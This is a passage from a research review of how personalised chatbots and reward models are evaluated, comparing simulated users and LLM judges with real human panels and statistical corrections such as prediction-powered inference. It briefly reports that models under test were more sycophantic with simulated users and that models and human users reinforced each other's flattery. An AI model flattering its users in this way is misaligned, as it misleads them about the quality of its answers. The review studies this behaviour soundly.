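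The researchers measured variety by converting messages into points, with similar meanings close together, and comparing the distances between users. In all four topics, the simulated users were much closer together than the real ones. The difference was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most and GPT-4o's stayed tightly clustered. A chatbot could therefore do well with hundreds of simulated users in distress but have been tested on only a narrow range of the troubles that real people bring to it.

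GPT-4o didn't write like the participants either. A newer model, GPT-5.4, scored the messages from 1 to 10 on several traits. For naturalness, which covers informal wording, mistakes and abrupt fragments, people averaged 7.3 and GPT-4o 2.3. GPT-4o also praised the assistant more than people did and repeated details from the profile it was given. For example, Maureen, the invented retired bus driver, might keep mentioning her old job.

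In response, the models under test were more sycophantic with simulated users than with people, and they gave more specific answers and expressed more opinions. A benchmark that uses such simulated conversations measures how a method behaves with GPT-4o, which may differ from how it behaves with people even if every final grade is fair.

The difference also developed over the course of a conversation. Kirk and colleagues estimated how far each side's sycophancy in one turn predicted the other's in the next, in roughly this form:

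model's score now = a × model's last score + b × user's last score

When a human user became one point more flattering, the model's next reply was about 0.15 points more flattering (b = 0.151). Flattery from the model also raised the user's, so the two reinforced each other. When GPT-4o played the user, the model instead became less flattering as the user became more so (b = −0.084). The same reversal appeared for treating the other side as a friend. These effects are small from one turn to the next, but because their direction changed, a test with simulated users would have missed that the chatbot and its user draw each other into flattery.

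Kirk and colleagues describe the simulator they tested, a general-purpose model with a profile in its instructions, as common but fairly naive. They don't treat their results as the limit of what simulation can do, and they point to newer methods that train a model specifically to act as a user. For those who keep using the simple kind, they recommend shuffling the order of the models, starting conversations from current news and adjusting the simulated users to write more like people.

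### When people don't want the personalised answer

In PRISM-X, the personalised model had learned from the same people who judged the models. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* used outside judges, but it looked more closely at where personalisation goes wrong. It took 550 conversations from 50 real chatbot users from existing collections. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to extract facts about each user from past conversations. Five models, including Llama 3.3 70B, then judged which facts were relevant to a new question and used those facts in their answers.

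Problems arose at every step. The share of extracted facts that annotators doubted or rejected was 22 percentage points higher when the model worked from real conversations than when it worked from synthetic ones. In just over half of the doubtful cases, the model had inferred too much from too little evidence, for example concluding from a single translation request that someone was learning French. Synthetic conversations hide this difficulty because they are often written to reveal a predetermined list of facts about the user.

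The models also marked more of the facts as relevant to a given question than annotators did (40% to 60%, compared with about 20%). One small model, for example, marked a user's creativity as relevant to a factual question about musical scales. Average agreement was higher among the models (a kappa of 0.60) than among the annotators (0.43), and it was lowest between models and annotators (0.30). A panel of different models would therefore have seemed reliable because its members agreed, even though they shared the same mistake.

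For the last step, the researchers gave the models only facts that most annotators considered relevant. Three annotators then compared each personalised answer with a generic one on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference. In 54.6% of cases, they judged the personalised answer no better than the generic one. Their average rating was 3.18, while the averages of the five LLM judges ranged from 3.41 to 4.02. The LLM judges' ratings also correlated only weakly with the human ratings, with coefficients between 0.11 and 0.38.

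Part of the inflation came from answers that made their personalisation explicit, with openings such as "Given your interest in machine learning". Several open models rated these answers higher, while the annotators were indifferent to them. Such openings made almost no difference to GPT-5.4's ratings, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the answers lower. The models that mentioned facts about users most often in their own writing also raised their ratings most for such mentions when judging, but five models are too few to say much about the cause.

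These figures reflect the judgments of three annotators who were not the users themselves and had to imagine which answer a user would prefer, given one fact about that user at a time. A real machine-learning enthusiast might enjoy the reference that an annotator found pointless, or find it more irritating than the annotator did. The 54.6% therefore doesn't measure how often the users themselves would have been disappointed. It does show that LLM judges rate personalisation more favourably than human judges with the same information.

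The paper's results on diversity are more mixed than those of Kirk and colleagues. It compared users by the facts a model had extracted about them, again measuring the average distance in meaning. Users from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, scored 0.656. Three synthetic datasets scored 0.649, 0.689 and 0.706, so the real users were less varied than those in two of the three. After the researchers filtered WildChat and selected 5,000 users, partly for their differences from one another, the score rose to 0.737. Selecting users this way makes any collection look more diverse, and the researchers did not apply the same filtering and selection to the synthetic datasets.

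The two findings are compatible because many WildChat users talk only about programming, whereas PRISM's organisers recruited people from all over the world and set them broad topics. A convenience sample of real users can be less diverse than a set of invented ones. The advantage of real data here was a pool large enough to choose a varied group from.

### A research tool that passed its simulated test

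*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* tested one personalised system in simulation and then with real users. The system, MyScholarQA, reads papers that a researcher has chosen, writes a profile of the researcher's interests, and suggests ways to tailor a report to them before writing it. The paper also surveyed 31 publications on personalisation from a leading language-processing conference in 2025 and found that only two had tested their methods on real users.

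For the simulated test, the researchers paired research questions with sets of published papers, treated each set as a user, and had LLM judges grade the results. MyScholarQA scored best among the systems compared on three of five measures of report quality. Judges given a user's profile chose personalised suggestions over generic ones 91% to 95% of the time, depending on which model wrote the suggestions.

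People were less impressed than the judge by the same kind of suggestion. In an early trial, five computer-science students liked the personalised and generic suggestions about equally often, roughly 60% of the time. The trial was very small, and all five students preferred the personalised reports to generic ones. Still, the judge's preference for the personalised suggestions more than 90% of the time mostly shows that they matched the profile, much as PERSONA's 96% showed that a model could recognise answers tailored to a profile.

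The researchers then interviewed 21 regular users of such tools for 90 minutes each. Participants were satisfied with 73% of what they saw, which confirmed the simulated test's finding that the system was useful. Their complaints about the rest fell into nine common types, none of which the automatic measures had detected. Of the suggestions they disliked, 44% would have restricted the report too much. Profiles used the wrong technical terms for someone's field or turned a detail of one paper into a general trait, and reports were often too vague.

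Some of these complaints would be hard to anticipate without talking to the user. A profile can be accurate and still list things its owner considers unimportant. One participant avoided complicated suggestions until the tool had shown it could handle simple ones. The interviews covered only MyScholarQA, so they can't show whether simulation ranks systems correctly. The study is useful because it identifies faults that developers can fix and that a win rate would not reveal.

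### Simulated customers and searchers

Researchers who test AI agents have had a similar problem. Many use τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests such as returning an order or changing a flight. A language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent's success rate depended considerably on which model played the customer. The same agent succeeded on 67.0% of shopping tasks with one simulated customer and 75.9% with another. People in four countries also played the customer on 18 tasks, which fell into six groups ranging from those the agent had always failed in simulation to those it had always completed. For Americans, the success rate in a group differed from the simulated rate by 15.1 percentage points on average. The gap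 was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the simulated customers represented the second group much less accurately.

Part of that gap is an artefact of how Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks, using only five simulated runs of each. The agent may have failed a task all five times by chance, and that task would then look easier on any new attempt, with or without a person. The sorting can't explain the difference between the two groups of speakers, because it was the same for both.

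In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on 165 tasks. They scored how closely each simulator matched people from 0 to 100, based on conversational behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent. Different groups of people scored 92.7 against one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who supplied more information at once and complained less. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

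Judging by these results, a newer model might not have solved the problem in PRISM-X. GPT-5 scored 72.4 on the index, and GPT-4o scored 71.2. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions to correct the faults they had found, some of its behaviors became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Both of these studies tested only one agent with people, so neither shows whether simulated customers rank agents wrongly. But the inflation probably differs between agents. An agent that is good at drawing information out of vague, impatient customers gains nothing from that skill when a simulated customer volunteers the order number in the first message.

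*AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026), a study of conversational search, compared a simulated user's ranking of 12 search systems, based on its satisfaction with their results, with the ranking from human relevance grades. Across three yearly test collections, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.66 for 2023 and 0.91 for both 2024 and 2025. Among the six closest systems, it was 0.33 in 2023, too low to distinguish from chance, and 0.87 in 2024.

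The rankings stayed about as accurate when Zerhoudi and colleagues removed the user's persona. The agreement came from the language model's ability to judge whether a passage answers a question, not from the persona. Similarly, in PRISM-X, shared general tastes could explain much of the correct order.

The way users were simulated affected estimates of how well a system would serve real ones. Real users wrote about 13 words per message, while a model playing a user wrote about 38, and fuller questions are easier to answer. On questions where real users found little, the simulation overestimated the quality of the results by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. It found a relevant passage in 57% of the cases where real users had found none. Telling the model to be brief reduced the overestimate only to 0.087. Training a small model on real users' messages reduced it to 0.014, which is statistically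 indistinguishable from zero. The original simulation had therefore ranked the systems correctly but underestimated how often users would fail, and a developer needs to know about those failures when deciding whether a system is ready for release.

Simulations can get the differences between conditions wrong, as well as the overall level. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared simulated users with the published results of an experiment in which people saw the start of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The results gave the rate of reliance for five subjects, such as law and college mathematics, and three levels of confidence in the AI's wording. The best simulated user's rates were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points,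 whereas assuming no difference would have given an error of 4.6 points.

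## Testing methods on recorded ratings from real people

New experiments with real users are slow and expensive, but researchers can reuse choices that people have already made. They let a method learn from some of a person's recorded choices, hide the rest, and count how many of the hidden ones it predicts correctly. The hidden choices came from the person rather than a language model, so the test isn't circular.

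Testing a method on recorded ratings requires a human panel, in which every judgment is linked to the person who made it. Some of the best-known preference data lacks that link. Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset has 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, but the published version does not show which annotator made each one.

### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The samples from Britain and the US roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and 33 smaller national studies covered other countries.

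Participants first described themselves, their values and how they thought an AI should behave. They then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something related to their values, and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the rating as a number from 1 to 100. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each turn.

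PRISM's panel is broad, but each participant supplied little data. The median participant held six conversations, and the whole task, including the survey, took 70 minutes on average. Everyone wrote in English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. The models all date from 2023 or earlier and had instructions to answer in 50 words or fewer. PRISM's recorded choices can therefore be used to test only whether a method predicts which of two short answers from older models someone preferred.

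### Community Alignment

A recorded choice also reveals only the preferences that people could express through the available answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between hand-picked answers expressing different values. In every country, people varied widely along two standard dimensions, traditional versus secular values and security versus self-expression. When 21 language models answered the same questions in English, they nearly always took the secular, self-expressive side, which matched only 41% of human preferences. If someone wants a religious answer to a question about grief and all four candidates are secular, the recorded choice will show only which secular answer they preferred.

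To find out how much this matters for learning, Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o choose the response closest to a given value. When GPT-4o chose among PRISM's original responses, methods that fine-tuned a chatbot on its choices barely moved the chatbot towards that value. The fine-tuned chatbots beat the original in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons when the choices were instead among four deliberately different responses that one model had written to each prompt. GPT-4o also graded the results, which is reasonable because the researchers had set the preferences themselves and were testing only the candidate responses. The experiment doesn't rule out learning other preferences from PRISM, such as a taste for bluntness.

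They then collected their own dataset, Community Alignment, using such varied candidates. It has 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices. Because the designers chose candidates to bring out differences in values, people probably disagree more in this dataset than they would over a chatbot's ordinary answers. The dataset is useful for learning what people disagree about, but a gain measured on it may overstate what personalisation would add in daily use.

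Newer panels are smaller and more specialised. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, had 1,095 Americans and Germans rate answers from a common pool. The answers were to questions about gender, and the ratings covered qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness. Even within a group such as women or liberals, agreement on toxicity was only between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale like kappa's, so a person's group is of little help in predicting how they will rate an answer.

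| Panel | People | Judgments per person | Do several people judge the same item? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 comparisons (median) | Only by coincidence |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 comparisons (median) | Yes, at least 10 people on each of 2,582 prompts |
| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 | 5 answers, each rated on five qualities | Yes, about 3 people per answer |
| He and colleagues | 32 | 100 comparisons per task | Yes, about 3 people per conversation |

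### SynthesizeMe's benchmark

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark built from recorded choices in PRISM and in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots.

They first kept only users with at least five preference pairs, which removed more than 10,000 of Chatbot Arena's 13,383 users. Next, they used GPT-4o-mini to remove questions on which reasonable people would be unlikely to disagree about the best answer. Finally, they had five LLM judges predict each remaining choice and dropped the pairs on which all five predictions matched. This left 723 people from PRISM and 131 from Chatbot Arena.

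Dropping the unanimous pairs removes cases where one answer is plainly nonsense, and the remaining choices are still the users' own. But a pair that divides five LLM judges may divide people by taste, or it may be a toss-up that the same person would decide differently tomorrow. The filter also pushes the scores of LLM judges towards 50%, especially those that did the filtering, because it removes the easy cases they got right.

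SynthesizeMe, which Ryan and colleagues tested on this benchmark, also uses personas but derives them from a real person's choices. A language model guesses why the user preferred each response and keeps the explanations that help predict some of the user's other choices. It then summarises these as a persona and adds the most informative past choices as examples. The table shows how often several models predicted the hidden choices.

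| Method | PRISM, 8B model | PRISM, 70B model | Chatbot Arena, 8B model | Chatbot Arena, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, no user information | 52.8% | 54.4% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| LLM judge, best version of SynthesizeMe | 55.2% | 57.8% | 61.6% | 62.0% |
| Pooled reward model | 64.3% | 63.5% | 68.3% | 71.5% |
| Pooled reward model plus persona | 63.1% | 64.0% | 67.3% | 72.2% |

SynthesizeMe clearly helped the LLM judges. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the past choices, since the 70B judge did slightly worse with a persona alone than with no information about the user. The personas were also not very specific to each user. GPT-4o-mini compared the 70B model's personas with what PRISM's participants had said they wanted from an AI, and found a strong match for 56% of them, compared with about 46% when the researchers paired each persona with a random participant.

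Adding a persona to the pooled reward model, which was much more accurate to begin with, changed its accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.7 percentage points across three model sizes and both datasets. The margins of error were about 1.7 points on PRISM and 5 on Chatbot Arena, and Ryan and colleagues do not claim a reliable gain. Three older personalised methods were much less accurate than the pooled model, but that comparison favours the pooled model because it trained on the full, unfiltered data.

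### Real gains and simulated gains

A later method did better on the same benchmark. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to infer what a user cares about in the current situation, write a weighted marking scheme, and score both responses by it. The 8B version predicted 65.3% of the PRISM choices, compared with 63.3% for their pooled reward model. Averaging 16 of these gradings and adding eight based on similar users' histories raised accuracy to 68.1%.

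Some of that improvement may owe little to personalisation, since a model that reasons before grading, and grades many times, might do better even without any information about the user. But the user's own history seems to matter, because P-GenRM's accuracy on PRISM fell to 57.7% when it graded only from the histories of eight similar users.

Raising accuracy from 63.3% to 65.3% removes about 6% of the pooled model's errors, and raising it to 68.1% removes about 13%. Lee and colleagues' method removed about half of the errors on PersonalLLM's simulated users. The benchmarks differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but personalised methods have so far shown much smaller gains on recorded human choices than on simulated ones.

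Dong and colleagues offer a way to judge how much gain to expect, which they call the room for personalisation. It is the gap between how well a method that ignores the user can do and how consistent the users are:

room = users' self-consistency − accuracy of the pooled verdict

For the five people studied, who chose between Reddit summaries, the majority verdict matched each person's choices 81% to 87% of the time, so no method could beat it by 20 percentage points on this data. If those people would repeat 90% of their own choices, a method could improve on the majority by only 3 to 9 points. For the planted users in P-SOUPS, who are perfectly consistent, the majority matched each user's choices only 51% to 59% of the time, which leaves 41 to 49 points for improvement.

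The simulated data also exaggerated how much fitting a reward model to individual users harms its performance on other tasks. Its scores on separate tests of safety and reasoning fell substantially when it was fitted to simulated users but changed little when it was fitted to the Reddit annotators.

### When the raters are not the users

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) also used human ratings, but the raters were not the users themselves. They took questions, user histories and personal rubrics (lists of what an answer for a particular user should cover) from an existing dataset. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the rubric and another that deliberately avoided it. Five hired annotators divided up the responses and scored them from 1 to 5, and another person made a final check.

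The preferred responses averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 for fit with the rubric in each subject area, and the rejected ones averaged about 1.5. This confirms that Gemini followed its instructions but, as with the people who played PERSONA's characters, it doesn't show that the user would have preferred the response that followed the rubric.

Ma and colleagues describe the two responses in each pair as equally good apart from the personal fit, but the rejected responses scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. This gap may help explain why Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate grader they tested, picked the preferred response in 72% to 76% of pairs even without seeing anything about the user. They attribute such scores partly to overlap between personal rubrics and what people like in general. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has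 understood a particular user. The benchmark also has only one question per user, so methods that learn from a person's choices on several questions have to work in a form they were not designed for.

They report that scores on their benchmark are better than scores on earlier personal benchmarks at predicting how well a reward model will guide a chatbot. But they judged the chatbot's answers by the same personal rubrics, so both measures rely on the assumption that the user wants answers that follow the rubric.

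*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected ratings from the users themselves. Participants used their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile from their past conversations, corrected it, and added events from the previous month. They then judged pairs of responses with those memories in mind. After quality checks, 821 judgments from 87 people remained. That is fewer than ten per person on average, but each judgment came from someone who knew whether a reference to their own life was welcome.

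### What to hold out

A score on recorded choices means different things depending on which choices the researchers hide. Suppose Maureen, the invented retired bus driver, were a real panel member.

| Hidden from training | What the test shows |
|---|---|
| A random selection of Maureen's choices | Whether the method can fill gaps in a record it largely knows |
| Every choice by Maureen and half the panel, apart from a few examples at the end | Whether it can adapt to a stranger |
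| Every choice by anyone on car bans | Whether it can carry her tastes over to a new question |
| Her most recent choices | Whether her earlier choices still predict what she wants |

A test on randomly selected pairs is the easiest to pass and the easiest to set up incorrectly. If Maureen rates four answers to one question, those ratings yield six pairs. Once the training data shows that she prefers A to B and B to C, a method can infer her preference between A and C, so hiding that pair doesn't test it. Different turns of one conversation can leak information in the same way, so researchers should keep each conversation on one side of the split.

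Splitting the data by person helps detect methods that merely memorise their users. Bose and colleagues divided PRISM into 643 people whose choices trained the shared part of each method and 643 who contributed only a few examples. VPL, a rival method, did well on people it had trained on but much worse on new ones. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses a similar split into seen and unseen users.

Splitting by prompt requires a panel in which many people answer the same questions, as in Community Alignment. Shared questions also allow a particularly clean test of personalisation. Suppose Maureen picked A from a set of responses and Colin picked B. A method that ignores the person must rank A and B the same way for both, so it is right about exactly one of them. Over all such disagreements it scores 50%, however well it predicts what people generally like. A score reliably above 50% must come from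 information about the individuals.

Ryan and colleagues split their data both by person and by time. They reserved half of the users for testing and used the final 30% of each user's conversations as the hidden choices. But in PRISM, a person's first and last conversations belong to the same short task, so their order does little to help researchers judge whether tastes last. Researchers have to return to the same people to find that out, as Kirk and colleagues did two years later for PRISM-X.

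### Few choices, and self-chosen topics

When each person makes only a few choices, random picks can look like a real preference. Suppose 1,500 people have no preference between long and short answers and pick at random. After six choices each, 22% of them, or about 330 people, will have picked the same kind at least five times and will seem to strongly prefer it. After 26 choices each, we would expect fewer than one person in the whole panel to have a similarly lopsided record, with at least 22 choices of the same kind. The median number of conversations per person is six in PRISM and 26 in Community Alignment.

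Hidden choices reveal these false preferences on average, because someone who picked at random before will do so again. But a typical PRISM user has too few hidden choices to show which individuals a method serves badly. Longer records are available for only a small number of people. *Drift* (2025) tests its method on six PRISM users with more than 50 pairs each. The Reddit data used by *One Adapts to Any* has about 3,750 pairs per person but covers only 40 people, all of whom judged summaries.

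Self-chosen topics can also make a method look personalised, as Castricato and colleagues recognised when they designed PERSONA. Kirk and colleagues measured how far topics depended on who was asking. Older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region. But 84% of the small clusters of similar questions were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants were among those who asked "Does God exist?", for instance. People also differed in their preferences when the question was the same, so topic can't account for all the differences in PRISM, but a method's score on it still reflects both topic and preference.

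When a panel is unrepresentative, overall results can also hide who is served worse. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 Americans from PRISM choose one chatbot for everybody. When all 100 were white, their choice served the population as a whole at least as well as a representative group's choice, but it served non-white participants worse. A benchmark that reports only average accuracy could miss the same problem in a personalised method.

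### Are human ratings good enough to be the standard?

The most basic objection is that recorded ratings may not measure preferences at all. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, the position paper mentioned earlier, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to explain why. Some people answer without having an opinion (non-attitudes), and others make up a preference on the spot (constructed preferences). Other answers reflect a misread task or an ambiguous word.

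The researchers looked in PRISM for cases where one person had rated nearly identical material more than once. In about 20% of these, the ratings differed by 15 points or more. One participant gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Of 44 large discrepancies on identical text, they classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors in the task and 1 as a genuine preference that had not settled.

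These figures can't show what share of PRISM's ratings are non-attitudes, because all 44 cases were inconsistent ones. A greeting is also a poor test of whether people have preferences, and Ryan and colleagues' filters were designed to remove questions like it. In addition, most preference-learning methods use only the order of the responses. If someone is in a better mood the second time and rates every answer 20 points higher, each rating looks unstable even though no preference has changed.

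Repeating whole comparisons would be more informative. Let r be the share of choices that people repeat when they see the same pair again, and assume they decide afresh each time. Then the best accuracy any predictor could reach, a, lies in the range

r ≤ a ≤ (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

If people repeat 80% of their choices, the highest accuracy a predictor can reach is between 80% and 89%. It is 80% if people have firm preferences on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, and 89% if they are equally unsure about every pair. A predictor can therefore be right more often than people repeat themselves, because a slip in either of two human answers can prevent a match, while a prediction is compared with only one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes 75 repeated judgments, which is a good precaution, but a repeat rate of 80% estimated from so few would be uncertain by about 9 percentage points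 either way.

Consistency checks can't detect when annotators interpret a question differently, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may be consistent. The researchers see this as a fault in the question that calls for clearer wording rather than personalisation. That is right if the aim is to measure one agreed quality. But for a chatbot that serves one person at a time, what that person means by "helpful" is a large part of what it needs to learn.

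In a dataset of judgments about harmful prompts, the more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half. Discarding inconsistent annotators would therefore make the standard stricter as well as less noisy.

When a simulated annotator disagrees with a recorded choice, the person may have made a slip. But a simulator can also reach high agreement by copying artefacts in the panel's ratings, such as a reaction to the wording of a question, and a larger panel with the same flaw would only confirm the mistake. Weak human data is a reason to repeat some questions, perhaps 5% of them as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, and to reword a few others, but it doesn't justify relying on a simulator that nobody has checked. A statistical correction based on a small human panel will also carry over any flaws in that panel's ratings.

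## Correcting simulated ratings with a small human panel

When simulated annotators supply most of the ratings in a test, researchers can have people rate a random sample of the same comparisons and use the differences to correct the simulated result. The test is then no longer circular, because its result depends on what people chose. However, the simulator usually saves less human work than researchers hope.

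### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this correction for any field with many machine predictions and few real measurements, such as genomics or astronomy. To estimate how often people prefer method A to method B, count a verdict for A as 1 and a verdict for B as 0. Then

corrected win rate = simulated win rate on all comparisons + average of (human verdict − simulated verdict) on the comparisons that both rated

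In an invented example, a simulated annotator rates 10,000 comparisons, and method A wins 64% of them. People rate a random 200 of the same comparisons. On those 200, method A wins 65% with the simulator and 57% with people. Subtracting this 8-point difference from 64% gives a corrected win rate of 56%.

Let S be the win rate the simulator would give over unlimited comparisons, and H the win rate people would give. On average, the first term equals S and the second equals H − S, so their sum is H. Because S cancels out whatever its value, the estimate would be right on average even if the simulator tossed a coin or always picked the longer answer.

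The method therefore requires no assumptions about the simulator, but it does require that the 200 comparisons are a random sample and that the people who rate them are the ones the claim is about. If people rate only the comparisons where the simulator's confidence seemed low, the difference between their ratings and the simulator's no longer represents the difference on the other 9,800.

More simulated data can't replace the human sample. If a judge keeps choosing longer answers, its verdicts look the same whether longer answers are better or the judge is biased toward length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) calls quality and the judge's preference for certain presentation perfectly confounded in such data. Separating them requires an assumption, which a few trusted labels can test for each judge, feature and task.

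### When a poor simulator makes the estimate worse

An estimate can be right on average and still be far off in any one study. With N simulated ratings, and n comparisons that people rated as well, the variance of the corrected win rate is roughly

Var(simulated) / N + Var(human − simulated) / n

The first term is close to zero when there are many simulated ratings, so the precision depends almost entirely on the second. Suppose that people and the simulator each choose A half the time, and that they agree on a share a of comparisons. The difference between their ratings is 0 when they agree and 1 or −1 when they don't, so its variance is 1 − a. The variance of the human ratings alone is 0.25. The corrected estimate is therefore more precise than one from the human ratings alone only if agreement is above 75%.

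At the 65% agreement GPT-4 reached in AlpacaFarm, combining 200 human ratings with unlimited simulated ones gives an estimate only as precise as one from 200 × 0.25 / 0.35, or 143, human ratings. The researcher would get a more precise estimate from the 200 human ratings alone.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ, that determines how far the estimate relies on the simulator:

corrected win rate = λ × simulated win rate + average of (human verdict − λ × simulated verdict)

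A λ of 1 gives the plain correction, and a λ of 0 gives the human average. The simulator's bias cancels out for any fixed λ, so researchers can choose the value with the least variance. That value is the covariance of the human and simulated verdicts divided by the variance of the simulated ones, and researchers estimate it from the comparisons that both the panel and the simulator rated.

In the balanced case, people and the simulator both choose A on a share a/2 of comparisons. The covariance is then a/2 − 1/4, and dividing by the variance of 1/4 gives a correlation of

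r = 2a − 1

The best λ equals r here. With unlimited simulated ratings, it reduces the variance by the factor 1 − r², so n human ratings are worth

n / (1 − r²)

The table shows what 200 human ratings are worth:

| Agreement with people | Correlation | Plain correction | Tuned correction | Margin of error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator | – | 200 | 200 | ±6.9 points |
| 56% | 0.12 | 114 | 203 | ±6.9 points |
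| 65% | 0.30 | 143 | 220 | ±6.6 points |
| 75% | 0.50 | 200 | 267 | ±6.0 points |
| 80% | 0.60 | 250 | 312 | ±5.5 points |
| 85% | 0.70 | 333 | 392 | ±4.9 points |

In PRISM-X, GPT-4o agreed with the people it simulated 56% of the time when it held its own conversations. If that rate applied to a balanced contest between two methods, all the simulated ratings together would add as much information as three more human ratings. If a simulator matched people's rankings as often as their own ratings did (79% of pairs), adding its ratings would make 200 human ratings as informative as about 300.

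Generating more simulated ratings doesn't help much either. At 80% agreement, 200 human ratings combined with 10,000 simulated ones are as informative as 309 human ratings alone, and an unlimited number of simulated ratings would raise that figure by only three.

### A limit on what any judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for yes/no verdicts on random samples, no unbiased estimator that treats the judge as a black box has lower variance than the tuned correction.

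They also prove that a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed if its verdicts match the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the true score of the system under test, such as the share of questions it gets right. In that case r² cannot exceed 0.5, so n human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth at most 2n human labels alone. This limit applies when an older, weaker model evaluates a new one. It also applies when a simulated annotator that predicts 65% of people's choices correctly is used to check a personalised method that predicts 70%.

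This condition doesn't hold when two methods are evenly matched, because the score is then 50% and any useful simulator agrees with people more often than that. A larger saving is therefore possible in principle, but by the formula it requires agreement above about 85%. In AlpacaFarm, one human matched the majority of three others only 66% of the time.

When people strongly prefer one option, a simulator can agree with them often without reducing the number of human ratings needed. Suppose people prefer A in 90% of comparisons, and a simulator picks A 90% of the time at random. The two agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of comparisons. The simulator also has the correct win rate, but its choices are uncorrelated with people's, so the researcher needs just as many human ratings. The researcher can't know that the win rate is correct without collecting those ratings.

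In practice, the gains were smaller than the limit. With GPT-4 as the judge and experts' verdicts on six chatbots as the ground truth, Dorner and colleagues found that the best possible gain came close to a doubling for some chatbots but never reached it. On a large set of exam questions, the gain exceeded a doubling only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model whose result was least in doubt.

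A judge that reports a probability instead of a verdict did somewhat better in every case tested. Simulated annotators could easily do the same, and "60% likely to prefer B" gives the correction more information than "B" alone.

### One hundred real answers

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested the correction on American surveys. One recorded what about 8,500 people had eaten in a day, and the aim was to estimate their average energy intake. The others were opinion questions, one about living standards with 691 respondents and one about the Supreme Court with 643. GPT-4o mini and three small open models simulated the answers, and the researchers used 100 real answers to correct them.

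The researchers tried two kinds of prompt, one with demographics and one with a persona that a model wrote from the person's earlier answers. They also tried fine-tuning on earlier answers to the same survey and fine-tuning on other surveys. The table averages the results over the three questions and gives errors as percentages of the true value.

| Simulation | Error, uncorrected | Error, plain correction | Error, tuned correction | Worth of 100 answers, plain | Worth of 100 answers, tuned |
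|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% | 68 | 104 |
| Persona | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% | 64 | 107 |
| Fine-tuned, same survey | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 63 | 102 |
| Fine-tuned, other surveys | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% | 57 | 101 |

Most of the fall in error came from the 100 people's answers. The average λ was between 0.05 and 0.3, so the tuned estimates relied mainly on those answers, and a survey of the same 100 people without any simulator would have been nearly as precise. The best result came from personas on the food survey, where the estimate from 100 human answers was as precise as one from 114 human answers without a simulator. The plain correction gave less precise estimates than the human answers alone in every case, as the variance formula predicts for weak simulators.

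Krsteski and colleagues also compared ways to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning the simulator and correcting it. The error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for the correction. Larger shares for fine-tuning gave more precise estimates but larger errors.

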